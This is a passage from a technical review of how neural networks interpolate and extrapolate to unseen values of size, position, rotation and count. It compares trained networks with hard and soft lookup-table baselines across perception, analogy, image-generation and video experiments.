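A test's tolerance must be smaller than the error a hard lookup table would make at the same value. The circle generators could be off by about 5% of the radius, and a hard table's error halfway across a gap is half the gap's width, so the gap must be wider than about a tenth of the radius. That is 1.25 pixels for a radius of 12.5 pixels and 2 pixels for a radius of 20. Training on every whole number of pixels leaves gaps of one pixel, which are too narrow for any radius above about 10.

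Scoring the table in the same way as the network and publishing both scores is safer still. The nearest-value baseline gives the score of a hard lookup table, and a soft table and a straight line should be scored too. Masuda, Eldo and Bandara (2026), in *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes*, found that a low error means little without such a comparison. They trained decoders to work out the state of a whole system from a few of its parts, using simulated epidemics, ecosystems and other systems of linked parts, and tested them at held-out settings of a control such as the infection rate. They also applied decoders trained on one kind of system to another. In some of those transfers the error was small, but a rule that gave every part the average of the observed readings did better, because the parts hardly differed. Straight-line decoders also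 did about as well as neural networks, with median transfer errors of 12.1% and 12.5% respectively in one comparison.

The most useful evidence is how the error changes with distance from the nearest training value, which a single average over all held-out values hides. For a hard lookup table on a steadily rising function, the error is zero at each training value and peaks in the middle of each gap, so its plot is a sawtooth. An analog readout that has learned the function should have nearly constant error across the same gaps.

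Experimenters also need to train the network many times from different random starting weights, called seeds. All the runs may agree at the training values, where the data determine the answer, and still disagree inside a gap. A good run may be luck, as it probably was when a few of Mitchell and Bowers's fully connected networks copied odd numbers correctly. Testing one trained network on thousands of pictures measures its performance precisely but doesn't show how a network trained from another seed would perform.

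The last control is to retrain the network with its value labels scrambled. In the circle example, the label 12 might now go with a 7-pixel circle and the label 13 with an 18-pixel one. A network can still memorise these pairs, but the order of the labels no longer helps it predict size. If the scrambled network still gives the true size for a held-out label, it must be getting the size some other way, or the scoring must be too lenient. A network that uses the order of the labels should also learn the scrambled version more slowly than the original, whereas one with a separate unit for every label learns both at the same speed. However, scrambling does not distinguish a soft lookup table from an analog readout, because both depend on neighbouring labels having similar answers.

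### A test with hard and soft tables as controls

Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, tested both kinds of table alongside a network that computes its answer. They used a detector that finds people in photographs and gives each detection a confidence score. Users choose a threshold and ignore detections that score below it. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more people but raises more false alarms, and this balance changes when pictures are blurred, noisy or foggy. Becker, Weiss and Hübner trained a second network to predict, from the detector's internal activity on one picture, how the detector performs at every threshold on pictures of that quality.

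They damaged the pictures in 17 ways, at severities from 1 to 5. Because severity is a graded quantity, they could hold out some of its values. Their hard lookup table was a classifier that guessed which training condition a picture came from and returned the stored performance curves for that condition. The soft table mixed the stored curves according to the classifier's probabilities. They compared both with a continuous decoder, which produced the curves directly from the detector's activity. The results table gives the average error of the predicted curves (lower is better).

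| Method | Trained on severities 3 and 5, tested on 4 | Trained on 1, 3 and 5, tested on 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same average curves for every picture | 0.1275 | 0.1096 |
| Hard lookup table | 0.0988 | 0.0705 |
| Soft lookup table | 0.0795 | 0.0549 |
| Continuous decoder | 0.0783 | 0.0557 |

In the first test, the decoder beat the soft table by 0.0012. Becker and colleagues had found this while exploring, so they wrote down the hypothesis and a rule for judging it before running the second test. The hypothesis failed. The decoder was worse by 0.0008, which is less than the soft table's variation between seeds (0.0019). It was slightly better at severity 2 and slightly worse at severity 4. Both methods clearly beat the hard table.

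The result is a reason not to trust small gains, but the test was poor at separating the two methods. At severity 4, the best stored curve from the training conditions would have had an error of about 0.020, while every method that had to judge the condition from a picture had an error of 0.078 or more. Most of the error therefore came from misjudging the condition. Averaging the true curves for severities 3 and 5 of the right kind of damage gave an error of 0.031. The held-out severities were so close to the stored ones that a lookup table with perfect recognition would have beaten every method on the list.

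In a larger experiment, Becker and colleagues used strengths from a continuous scale and also applied two kinds of damage to the same picture. They trained on 307 conditions, including ten strengths of each of 15 kinds of damage, and tested on 710 new ones, with five seeds for each of the two main methods. Between the stored strengths, the soft table had an error of 0.038 against the decoder's 0.045, and the decoder had the lower error in only 2% of conditions. On new combinations of damage, the decoder had the lower average error, 0.080 against 0.084. Its lead grew with distance from the nearest training condition, from 0.001 in the nearest quarter of the combinations to 0.009 in the furthest.

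They had predicted all three results. However, the decoder's lead came from making fewer large errors, since it won in only 46% of the combinations. The lead also depended on a more detailed output, since a coarser version of the decoder lost to the soft table. It was largest for pairs of damage that never occurred together in training, so it is mostly evidence about recombination. The soft table was better here at interpolating between closely spaced values, even though it does not compute the effect of a given severity.

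### Is a soft lookup table analog too?

A soft lookup table gives each stored value a weight that depends on how close it is to the new value. These weights change gradually as the new value changes, much like the activity of overlapping tuned units, so the table contains an analog code. One could object that this leaves nothing to test, since the lookup table, the supposed alternative to analog generalisation, also uses the order and spacing of a code.

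The objection is right about the code. Lucas (2015) goes further and shows that, in human function learning, learning an explicit rule and relying on similarity can be two descriptions of the same solution. The argument relies on a mathematical equivalence between a standard way of fitting functions and a standard way of predicting from similar examples. Even the straight line in the *x*² example is a weighted sum of stored answers. At 3 it gives ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 36 = 12, and at 10 it gives 3 × 64 − 2 × 49 = 94. The weights add up to 1 in both cases, but the answer at 10 requires a negative weight.

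The sign of the weights makes the difference that a test can detect. Inside a gap, the straight line has positive weights, so it is a soft lookup table with an unusual choice of weights. More generally, if a function only rises or only falls, the correct answer in a gap lies between the answers on either side, so some positive weights will produce it. A test in such a gap can rule out a hard table, or a Gaussian table of a given width, but not every soft table. Showing that the network's internal code is ordered does not rule them out either, because a soft table's code is ordered too.

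A lookup table fails on a held-out value whose correct answer lies outside the range of all the stored answers. This can happen when extrapolating a rising function, or between training values if the function turns around in the gap. Suppose a network learns *x*² from −3, −2, 2 and 3. The stored answers are 4 and 9, and the correct answer at 0 is 0. A soft lookup table with positive weights can't go below 4, whatever its width, and the straight line from −2 to 2 gives exactly 4, so a network that answers 0 must be doing something other than soft lookup or linear interpolation. The network's answer should fall clearly outside the stored range, because a model like DeLosh and colleagues' associative one can stray slightly past it.

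A network that fails this test may still have an analog code and a readout that uses its spacing. The readout would fail at 0 if it fits straight lines, or if its output layer can produce only answers that occurred in training. To tell which is happening, experimenters have to change the internal code directly and see how the output responds.

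## Visual recognition and reasoning on unseen values

Unlike a circle generator that receives its radius as a number, a network that judges pictures receives only pixels, so it must form its own representation of size, brightness, position or number before it can respond to an unseen value. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2019 to 2021 and used networks that are small by current standards. Their scores are out of date, but the experiments help show whether a failure arises in the representation or in the readout.

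### Reading a value off a picture

Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 networks, using 17 methods, to report the properties of what a picture shows. Their pictures included flat white shapes, coloured objects in a simple room, and photographs of objects on a robot's finger. In the extrapolation test with flat shapes, horizontal position ran from 0 to 31, and the training pictures included no position above 24. The score was

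*R*² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the property),

so 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the errors are as large as the spread of the values themselves.

Scores fell well below those on a random split for every method, and fell furthest on the robot photographs. On the coloured rooms, however, networks handled interpolation and recombination, though not extrapolation. Schott and colleagues suspect the reason is that the floor and walls always fill the same part of the picture. A new floor colour then changes only how strongly the same inputs are active, much like a single-number code, whereas moving an object activates different pixels, which is closer to a row of overlapping tuned units.

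The random split is a lenient comparison for interpolation. If every second one of the 32 positions were missing from training, a lookup table that recognised the other positions perfectly would be off by one step on the missing ones. Since the variance of the positions is about 85, it would still score an R² of 1 − 1/85, or 0.99. A network whose score drops sharply on such a quantity does worse than this table.

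When only one property had unseen values, the networks still predicted the other properties almost as well as before, though less consistently. For example, they could still find the position of an object of unfamiliar size. On the unseen property, their answers tended to be too close to the average in the training data. Schott and colleagues divided the distance between a network's answer and that average by the distance between the correct answer and the average, and nearly all the ratios were below 1. A hard lookup table could also produce such ratios. If the average training position is 12 and the correct answer is 28, a table that returns 24 has a ratio of 12/16, or 0.75.

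On three of the four datasets, the networks' answers for unseen values correlated negatively with the correct ones, at −0.48 or lower. A hard lookup table would have kept returning the value at the edge of the training range. The networks' answers instead moved back towards the average as the true value moved further away, which looks more like the drift that Kang and colleagues described.

Schott and colleagues tested whether the readout caused the errors by training one on the true property values instead of a network's code. It scored at least 0.996 on every split, including extrapolation, so they concluded that the codes caused the errors. But this readout only had to copy numbers, which is a linear task, so its success does not show that a readout would succeed on a harder one.

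### Separate codes for separate properties

A network's internal code is disentangled when each property has its own part, such as one number for size and another for position. Many researchers hoped that disentanglement would help networks generalise. In Schott and colleagues' experiments, methods designed to produce it did worse on unseen values than networks trained directly on labelled pictures. Among the disentanglement methods, however, better separation correlated with better scores (correlation 0.63).

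Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested the idea by having networks redraw pictures. They used variational autoencoders, a type of autoencoder, some of them with a penalty that encourages the numbers in the compressed code to represent separate properties. With the flat shapes, Montero and colleagues removed three different sets of pictures:

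- ellipses in the lower right corner within one range of sizes and rotations, which was one of 243 groups of combinations;
- all squares in the right half, while other shapes still appeared there and squares still appeared on the left;
- every shape in the right half.

Only the last removal creates held-out values, while the other two test recombination. All the networks could redraw the missing ellipses, which closely resembled pictures in the training set. None could redraw the missing squares or the shapes at unseen positions. Given a square on the right, networks with well-separated codes drew another shape that had appeared there in training, while the others tended to draw a blob in the correct place. The degree of separation did not affect how well the networks generalised.

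Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and gave the drawing part of the network the true property values, which are already perfectly separated. It still failed, so the problem was in the readout. Schott and colleagues' readout, by contrast, had extrapolated almost perfectly from the same kind of input.

The difference probably lies in the output. To copy a position of 28, a network has to continue a straight line, but to draw a shape there, it has to turn on pixels near the right edge that were black in every training picture. It had only been trained to keep those pixels off, like the last output unit in Marcus's task.

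A harder task did not help either. Montero and colleagues gave networks two pictures and an instruction to change one property of the first to match the second. The networks learned highly separated codes, but their error score still rose from 32 on training pictures to 19,139 in the extrapolation test, and from 50 to 346 in the test that withheld a whole range of combinations.

*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports progress with networks that encode each object in a picture separately. These networks still redrew shapes poorly at new rotations when the rotation created unfamiliar local features. They succeeded on a new dataset in which rotation only rearranged familiar local features, and could even draw shapes outside the training set. A value may therefore be new for the whole object while every piece of the picture is familiar,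 and the network may only need to recombine those pieces.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) says that researchers still debate how much separation helps. It also criticises tests that remove only one corner of the possible combinations, because a test picture can then share all but one of its relevant properties with a training picture. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) also calls the relationship unclear, and concentrates on properties that interact, where existing methods are known to perform poorly.

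### Analogies with unseen values

Some tasks depend only on how amounts compare. *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019) describes visual puzzles in which a first row of three panels follows a rule, such as a steady increase in the number of shapes. The network then sees two panels of a second row and chooses which of four candidates completes it by the same rule, which may now apply to another property, such as the darkness of lines. Each property had ten values. To test interpolation, Hill and colleagues withheld 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 from training, although 1 is strictly extrapolation because it lies below the lowest training value. To test extrapolation, they withheld 6 to 10, so the test shapes were darker, larger or more numerous than any in training.

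The choice of wrong candidates mattered a great deal. In ordinary training, they showed random values of the relevant property, so the correct panel was often the only one that completed any rule. A network could then find the correct panel without using the first row. When Hill and colleagues trained a network without the first row, it still scored 97%. In what they call contrasting training, every wrong candidate completed the second row by some other rule, and the network without the first row scored only 32%, where guessing gives 25%.

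| Held-out values | Wrong candidates in the test | Ordinary training | Contrasting training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Contrasting | 45% | 93% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Random | 89% | 65% |
| 6 to 10 | Contrasting | 43% | 62% |
| 6 to 10 | Random | 44% | 45% |

Contrasting training raised accuracy on unseen values from 43% to 62% for questions that required the first row, but made almost no difference for the others. The networks that scored 62% on unseen values scored 94% on familiar ones. (The paper's text attributes the 62% to networks trained on a mixture of both kinds of question, but its full results list 56% for those networks.)

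A hard lookup table could match the networks' 93% on interpolation if it always broke ties upwards. It would treat 3, 5 and 7 as 4, 6 and 8, which still increase steadily, and matching panels would still match. The extrapolation test is much better at detecting such a table, because the table would treat every value from 6 to 10 as a 5 and could only guess among the candidates. The networks' 43% on extrapolation, though lower, is therefore evidence that they distinguished between some of the unseen values.

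### Turning absolute amounts into relative ones

Hill's extrapolation test gives one score for everything beyond the training range. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, measured how accuracy changes with distance from that range. Their pictures show a green square whose size, brightness and position each have 42 levels. The network answers questions of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" by choosing among seven squares. If B is 4 pixels wider than A, the answer is the square 4 pixels wider than C.

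Webb and colleagues divided the levels into six regions of seven levels each and trained only on the lowest region. The squares were therefore 3 to 15 pixels wide in training and 73 to 85 pixels wide in the furthest region. A hard lookup table would treat all the larger squares as 15 pixels wide and score about 14%, the same as guessing.

Their remedy, temporal context normalisation, works on the internal code. An encoder turns each picture into 256 numbers. The network then takes the codes for A, B, C and one candidate, and processes each of the 256 units separately. If a unit's activities for the four pictures are *z*₁ to *z*₄, it computes their mean and standard deviation,

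μ = ¼ Σ *z*ⱼ and σ = √(¼ Σ (*z*ⱼ − μ)² + ε),

and replaces each activity with

γ·(*z*ⱼ − μ)/σ + β.

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β in training. A recurrent network reads the four normalised codes in order and gives the candidate a score. The network scores all seven candidates this way and chooses the one with the highest score.

Suppose one unit's activity equals the width of the square, with γ = 1 and β = 0.

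| Widths of A, B, C and the answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 9, 13 (training region) | 8 | 3.6 | −1.39, −0.28, 0.28, 1.39 |
| 73, 77, 79, 83 | 78 | 3.6 | −1.39, −0.28, 0.28, 1.39 |
| 13, 37, 49, 73 | 43 | 21.6 | −1.39, −0.28, 0.28, 1.39 |

If ε is ignored, replacing every activity *z* with *pz* + *q*, for a positive *p*, changes the mean to *p*μ + *q* and the standard deviation to *p*σ. The normalised activity is then (*pz* + *q* − *p*μ − *q*)/(*p*σ), which equals the original value, (*z* − μ)/σ. Normalisation therefore converts an unseen absolute width into a relative width seen in training before the input reaches the recurrent network.

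The next table gives the accuracy of some of the versions that Webb and colleagues compared, averaged over eight training runs.

| Normalisation | Training region | Region 2 | Region 4 | Region 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the four pictures of a question | 99.1% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 61.6% |
| Over small groups from different questions | 83.4% | 56.1% | 50.5% | 46.3% |
| Over five pictures, mixing two questions | 55.3% | 41.5% | 33.3% | 31.6% |
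| None | 94.8% | 23.9% | 19.1% | 16.7% |

Without normalisation, accuracy fell sharply as soon as the values left the training region. The version with five-picture groups shows that the calculation has to match the structure of the task. In a separate test that multiplied the levels by up to six, accuracy at the largest multiple was 48.7% with context normalisation and 16.7% with no normalisation.

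The algebra guarantees success only if the encoder's activity keeps changing linearly with the quantity outside the training range, and the encoder had never seen squares with values outside that range. In the furthest region, accuracy was 87% for brightness, 77% for size, 57% for vertical position and 37% for horizontal position. Webb and colleagues point out that brightness already enters the network as a number, whereas convolutional layers tend to discard position. They also examined the direction along which the normalised codes varied most. In the training region, a code's place along this direction increased almost linearly with the relative amount, and the pattern was similar in the other regions.

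This is good evidence of an analog code that extends beyond the training values, but much weaker evidence about the readout. The three rows of normalised activities above are identical, so a recurrent network that had only memorised the patterns from the training region could also answer the other two questions. The designers also had to know in advance that only relative amounts mattered. The method would be useless for naming a width, because it discards the mean.

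Context normalisation also raised accuracy on Hill and colleagues' extrapolation test, from 62% to 74.2%, when Webb and colleagues normalised the two rows separately. They did this because the first row contained familiar values and the second unseen ones. Normalising the rows together gave only 67.6%.

When a task needs absolute amounts, the network can store the mean and standard deviation and reapply them after processing the normalised values. Webb and colleagues did this with a network that predicted the next frame of a video of a moving, growing square. It learned from squares 3 to 13 pixels wide and predicted squares 13 to 31 pixels wide with a mean squared error of 0.0056, compared with 0.0675 without normalisation. This is weaker evidence than the analogy results, because the part of the network that encoded and drew the frames had apparently been trained on the larger squares.

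### What has improved since

In a more recent approach, the network learns how its internal code for an image changes when an amount, such as the angle of rotation, changes. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits on a noisy background. The digits could appear at ten rotations, 36° apart, but training included only those from −72° to 72°.

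The encoder turns a picture into a code of 70 numbers. The operator is a 70-by-70 matrix, φ, that should turn the code for a digit into the code for the same digit rotated by one more step. In training, the network receives two copies of a digit, rotated by known numbers of steps, *k*₁ and *k*₂. It multiplies the first code by φ to the power −*k*₁ and the second by φ to the power −*k*₂, which should undo both rotations, and a penalty pushes the two results to agree. A classifier then predicts the digit from the first result.

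During testing, the rotation is unknown, so the network undoes each possible number of rotation steps in turn. It then classifies the version whose code is closest to any of 2,000 stored codes for upright digits.

| Rotation | Plain network | Learned operator, rotation unknown | Learned operator, rotation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 77.3% | 85.4% | 96.1% |
| 72° | 75.1% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| 108° (unseen) | 31.7% | 87.4% | 95.8% |
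| 180° (unseen) | 25.6% | 86.7% | 95.7% |

With the rotation given, accuracy was 96.3% at 72° and barely fell at the unseen rotations. The plain network has the same encoder and classifier but no operator. The operator succeeds because a network that has learned one 36° step well can repeat it to undo rotations it never saw, such as five steps for 180°. As with context normalisation, the classifier then receives a familiar code. The search for the closest stored code is a kind of lookup, but it works only because the operator has already undone the rotation.

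Results for position were less even. Training covered shifts of up to 4 pixels in either direction. At the largest horizontal shift, 14 pixels, the learned operator reached 71.7% when it had to infer the shift, while the plain network reached 28.3%.

Both quantities are unusually convenient because they are cyclic. A digit that leaves one side of the picture reappears on the other, and ten rotations bring it back to the start. On a circle, 180° lies inside the 216° gap between 72° and 288°, so a test at 180° involves interpolation across a very wide gap. Dinh and Deny also trained the operator to return to its starting point after 70 steps, which suits both quantities because 70 is a multiple of the 10 rotations and the 14 shifts that complete a cycle. Size, brightness and number are not cyclic, and these experiments did not include them. Dinh and Deny acknowledge that nobody has yet shown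 such methods working on unseen values in large, complex datasets, and that there is no theory of how far beyond the training range an operator stays accurate.

Pretraining on photographs is a more common way to get useful codes. In *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?*, Sarkar, Kim and Sun (2025) trained an ImageNet-pretrained network further to distinguish some positions, orientations or shapes. They then gave it pictures with other values and clustered the resulting codes. The clusters matched the true values better for interpolation than for extrapolation, and with enough training values the interpolation match was nearly perfect. With photographs of 200 bird species, where interpolation meant new species from familiar families, neither interpolation nor extrapolation was consistently easier.

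Clustering requires only that different values have different codes, so a network that scrambled the order of the positions could score as well as one that preserved it. The ImageNet photographs also show objects in many positions and orientations, so these values were probably in the network's training data.

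## Image and video generators asked for unseen values

The circle generators of Sethi and colleagues are diffusion models, which draw by removing noise. In training, the model receives a noisy picture, the noise level, and the value the picture shows, such as a radius of 12 pixels. It predicts the noise, and training reduces the squared error of the prediction. To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts some of the noise it predicts at each of 250 steps. At every step, it represents the requested radius as a list of 384 numbers and each of the picture's 1,024 small patches as a similar list. The layers pass information between these lists, so the radius can affect whether each patch becomes circle or background.

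Write the noisy picture as *z* = *a*·*x* + *b*·*ε*, where *x* is the clean picture, *ε* is the noise, and *a* and *b* set the mixture. Of all possible functions, the one with the lowest training error in effect estimates the clean picture as

Σₙ *w*ₙ*x*ₙ / Σₙ *w*ₙ, where *w*ₙ = exp(−|*z* − *a*·*x*ₙ|²/2*b*²),

with the sums taken over the training pictures that have the requested radius. This is a soft lookup table with Gaussian weights. No training picture has a radius of 12.5 pixels, so for that request there is nothing to sum, and the training error favours no drawing over any other. What a network draws there depends on what its weights, trained on other radii, happen to do with the new code.

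### What the interpolation scores can show

Sethi and colleagues trained separate generators, from random weights, on four graded quantities in a set of tests they call the Visual Generative Lab. Each training set had 10,000 pictures of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Quantity | Training values | Interpolation test | Extrapolation test | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radii of 5 to 20 pixels, in whole pixels | Midpoints | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | Overlap with the ideal circle is at least 90% |
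| Position | 32 × 32 grid, from −18 to 18 pixels each way | Midpoints | 320 positions, 4.6 or 5.8 pixels outside the grid | Centre is within 2 pixels |
| Rotation | 45° to 315°, in whole degrees | Midpoints | Whole degrees from 316° round to 44° | Angle is within 5° |
| Count | 2 to 7 circles | None | 0, 1, 8 and 9 circles | Count is exact |

All the generators scored 100% on their training values. The next table compares their scores on other values with the nearest-value baseline, which Sethi and colleagues also calculated. The generators' scores are averages over three training seeds, or ten for rotation.

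| Quantity | Interpolation, network | Interpolation, hard lookup table | Extrapolation, network | Extrapolation, hard lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 96.8% | About 70% | 51.5% | 7.1% |
| Position | 97.4% | 100% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Rotation | 100% | 100% | 68.0% | 11.2% |
| Count | – | – | 52.5% | 0% |

The interpolation score for position is no evidence of generalisation. The grid points are 36/31, or 1.16, pixels apart, so no point between them is more than 0.82 pixels from a training position. A generator that copied the nearest training position would always pass the 2-pixel tolerance, and the trained networks did slightly worse than such a generator would. Copying would start to fail only if the grid spacing exceeded 2.8 pixels.

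The size test rules out a hard lookup table, which would copy the nearest training radius. Copying passes at 12.5 pixels, where the overlap is (12/12.5)² = 0.92, but fails at 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5 pixels, four of the fifteen midpoints. The networks failed on only 3.2% of all the in-between circles, so even if every failure fell at those four sizes, they got about 88% of the circles there right, where a hard table would have got none. The test does not exclude a soft table, because averaging the two neighbouring radii would have given exactly the right size.

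For rotation, the error score cannot distinguish a correct arrow at an unseen angle from a copy of the nearest whole-degree arrow. Sethi and colleagues measured angles by comparing each drawing with stored arrows at whole degrees, so a perfect arrow at 100.5° counts as 0.5° off, just as a copy of the 100° arrow would. The networks' average error at these midpoints was 0.54°.

The errors at the training angles, where a perfect drawing scores 0, allow an indirect check. The networks averaged 0.30° there, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.48° if the drawn angles scatter around the target in a bell curve. The same scatter around 100.5° would give a measured error of 0.54°, which matches the reported figure. Copying one of the two neighbouring angles at random, with the same scatter, would give 0.65°. The same calculation predicts 0.52° for the network with the smallest error at the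 training angles and 0.57° for the one with the largest, and both match the measured errors. The networks therefore probably did draw in-between angles, although blending two neighbouring angles would produce the same numbers.

The appendices contain a harder interpolation test, with wider gaps between the training angles. Each result in this table below the first row comes from a single network.

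| Training angles | Gap width | Network's average error at midpoints | Hard lookup table's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° to 315° | 1° | 0.54° | 0.5° |
| 90° to 255° | 15° | 2.4° | 7.5° |
| 90° to 240° | 30° | 3.1° | 15° |
| 45° to 285° | 30° | 2.6° | 15° |
| 30° to 300° | 30° | 10.6° | 15° |

Across gaps of 15° and 30°, the networks were clearly more accurate than a hard lookup table, though one was better by only a modest margin. This is stronger evidence of interpolation than the 100% in the main results, even though the errors are larger. It does not rule out a soft table, because all the test angles are midpoints.

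### A gap across most of the range

In *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*, Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024) had already asked whether diffusion models can fill a much wider gap. They trained a DDPM, a standard type of diffusion model, on pictures of a small white circle on a black background. The circle's centre was always in the left or right fifth of the picture, never in the three fifths between.

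This model did not receive a requested position. Deschenaux and colleagues instead trained a separate classifier to tell left from right, and used it to adjust the picture at each denoising step. Ordinarily, such guidance pushes the picture towards one class. They pushed towards both at once, with equal strength. If *p* is the classifier's probability for "left", the combined push follows the slope of

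log *p* + log(1 − *p*) = log *p*(1 − *p*),

which is highest at *p* = ½. The guidance thus favours pictures that the classifier cannot assign to either side.

Over ten runs with different classifiers, 78% of the pictures had a circle in the unseen middle region, and about 4% had no circle or two circles. A model that only retrieved stored training pictures would never put a circle in the middle, and one that averaged them would produce faint circles at both sides. Drawing a circle in the middle also requires lighting pixels that were black throughout training, which Montero and colleagues' autoencoders could not do. One likely reason this model could is that it was largely convolutional, so the weights that draw a circle at the side also operate in the middle.

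Deschenaux and colleagues got similar results with photographs of faces. They used classifiers to remove mild smiles from the training set, leaving up to 60,000 faces that were clearly smiling or clearly not. When guided towards both classes, the model drew many faint smiles. It also produced intermediate ages, and hair colours between blond and black. Some mild smiles may have slipped through the filter, so the team compared generated faces with their closest training pictures and found no sign of copying from the larger training sets. When trained on only 5,000 faces, the model appeared to memorise some extreme examples. The circle experiment gives cleaner evidence, because the exact position of each training circle is known.

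But drawing a circle anywhere in the middle 60% of a picture is much easier than drawing one at a requested position. Deschenaux and colleagues report that they could not reliably produce a narrow range of values, such as one exact skin tone, and that the method worked poorly for objects rotating in three dimensions. The result also depended on the classifier. With classifiers whose output changed more gradually across the gap, over 90% of the circles landed there, but training did not always produce such a classifier. The experiment therefore shows that a diffusion model can draw values absent from its training data, but not that it has an ordered code for them.

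### Just outside the training range

The extrapolation scores of Sethi and colleagues' generators are more informative, because a lookup table's answers are clearly wrong outside the training range. Neither kind of table ever draws a radius above 20 pixels, the largest in training, so for requests above 20 its answer is close enough only at 21. All three size networks usually drew correct circles up to a radius of 24 pixels, at which a circle has 44% more area than the largest in training. They also succeeded at 3 and 4 pixels, below the smallest training radius.

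One network still succeeded at 26 pixels, but all of them failed from 27 pixels, where the circles began to look square. Even at 30 pixels, though, the outputs overlapped the ideal circle more than a copy of a 20-pixel circle would have, so the networks do not appear to have been retrieving a stored circle when they failed.

In separate runs, a network trained on radii of 9 to 16 pixels succeeded only up to 18, while one trained on 11 to 26 succeeded up to at least 32. The limit moved with the training range, so the size of the canvas does not explain it. This is what one would expect if the readout follows the order of the sizes for a short distance past the training range and then breaks down.

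Results were weaker for position, with accuracy of 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the grid and 11% at 5.8 pixels. When asked for the furthest positions, the networks usually drew the circle too close to the centre, just outside the training range, and sometimes added a small extra fragment.

Results on unseen counts varied greatly between seeds. One network failed on every unseen count except zero, while another usually drew the right number when asked for one, eight or nine circles but drew one to three when asked for none. Eight is outside the range of stored counts, so averaging them cannot produce it. But the training circles always occupied sites on a fixed grid, so drawing eight circles may require only a new combination of familiar sites.

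### Ten networks that agree until the test leaves the range

For rotation, Sethi and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their seed. At the midpoints, their average errors were all between 0.52° and 0.57°, but outside the training range the networks fell into three groups.

| Number of networks | Average error outside the range | Accuracy outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.5° to 1.9° | 99.9% to 100% |
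| Three | 8.4° to 15.3° | 32% to 63% |
| Three | 42.9° to 59.3° | 37% to 53% |

Hardly any of them are close to the average of 68%. Using three seeds, as was done for the other quantities, could also have given a misleading result. If 30% of seeds lead to the worst behaviour, a set of three seeds will include none of them about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34).

In the worst group, the errors were concentrated within about 15° of 0°, the angle furthest from the training range. One of these networks drew X-shaped blobs there. Overlaying the arrows for 45° and 315° also makes a rough X, so this network may have been blending the pictures at the two edges of the range. Sethi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

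As in Dinh and Deny's test with rotated digits, the unseen angles lie in a gap on the circle, here from 315° to 45°. But the networks received each angle as its sine and cosine. The cosine never exceeded 0.71 in training and is 1 at 0°, so the cosine input went well outside its training range. The four successful networks must have learned a readout that works for such inputs, while the other six learned weights that fit the training data equally well but fail on these inputs.

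### How the requested value enters the network

The generators described so far used what Sethi and colleagues call a linear embedding. It multiplies the radius by a list of learned weights, adds constants, and passes the result through two small layers. Other versions used a sinusoidal embedding or a rotary embedding. The rotary embedding rotates a learned list of numbers by angles proportional to the value.

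Extrapolation was much worse with the rotary and sinusoidal embeddings than with the linear one. For size, it was 51.5% with the linear embedding, 9.9% with the rotary one and 7.1% with the sinusoidal one, the same as with a hard lookup table. For rotation, the figures were 68.0%, 38.1% and 26.6%. Interpolation barely changed, and was still 95.3% for size with the rotary embedding. A plot of the size embeddings suggests one reason for the drop in extrapolation. As the radius grows, the linear embedding follows a smooth path that nearly always moves in the same direction, so 22 pixels lies a little further along than 20. The sinusoidal embedding changes direction often, and beyond 20 pixels it may produce combinations of activity that the later layers never received in training.

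When Sethi and colleagues replaced the number with a sentence stating it, interpolation failed too. They passed the sentence through CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and kept CLIP's weights fixed. The generator still drew every training size correctly, but got only 13.3% of the in-between sizes right, compared with 70% for a hard lookup table. For rotation, interpolation fell to 60.9%. Each result comes from a single network, but they suggest that CLIP does not place the sentence for 12.5 pixels usefully between those for 12 and 13. If so, numbers that are close together can give the generator very different inputs.

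Hard lookup also appears in one of the study's experiments. Generators were trained on both position and rotation, with only four angles, 90° apart, encoded by a sinusoidal embedding that did not repeat after a full turn. When asked for angles outside that range, they drew nearly every arrow at the nearest training angle. In the same family of experiments, asking for a position outside the training range reduced accuracy on familiar sizes from nearly 100% to 8.9%, whereas Schott and colleagues' networks could still predict an object's other properties when one was unfamiliar.

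Sethi and colleagues raised the number of training pictures from 10,000 to 80,000 without adding new feature values, and no extrapolation score changed by more than the variation between seeds. A network with 14 times as many weights did better on position and count, but not on size or rotation.

They also tested eight public text-to-image models with prompts for red circles of six sizes, from 10% to 90% of the picture's width. None scored above chance on size. When the requested width rose by 10 pixels, the drawn width rose by less than 1 pixel. The test shows that a model can draw circles of many sizes without linking them to the size in the prompt. It does not involve held-out values, because nobody outside the companies that built the models can say which sizes their training pictures contained.

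### Balls at speeds missing from training

In video, the input often contains the value that the model has to reproduce. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models on simulated films of moving balls. (This is a different team from the Kang and colleagues who studied networks drifting towards a constant.) The models received the first three frames and generated the other 29. In the simplest films, one ball moved at a steady speed, so a model only had to keep it moving at that speed.

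A model with 310 million weights, trained on three million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 for speeds inside the training range, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method produced on correct videos. For balls with speeds and sizes outside the training range, the error was 0.427. Neither more videos nor larger models reliably reduced this error. For one model size, it fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358, as the training data grew a hundredfold.

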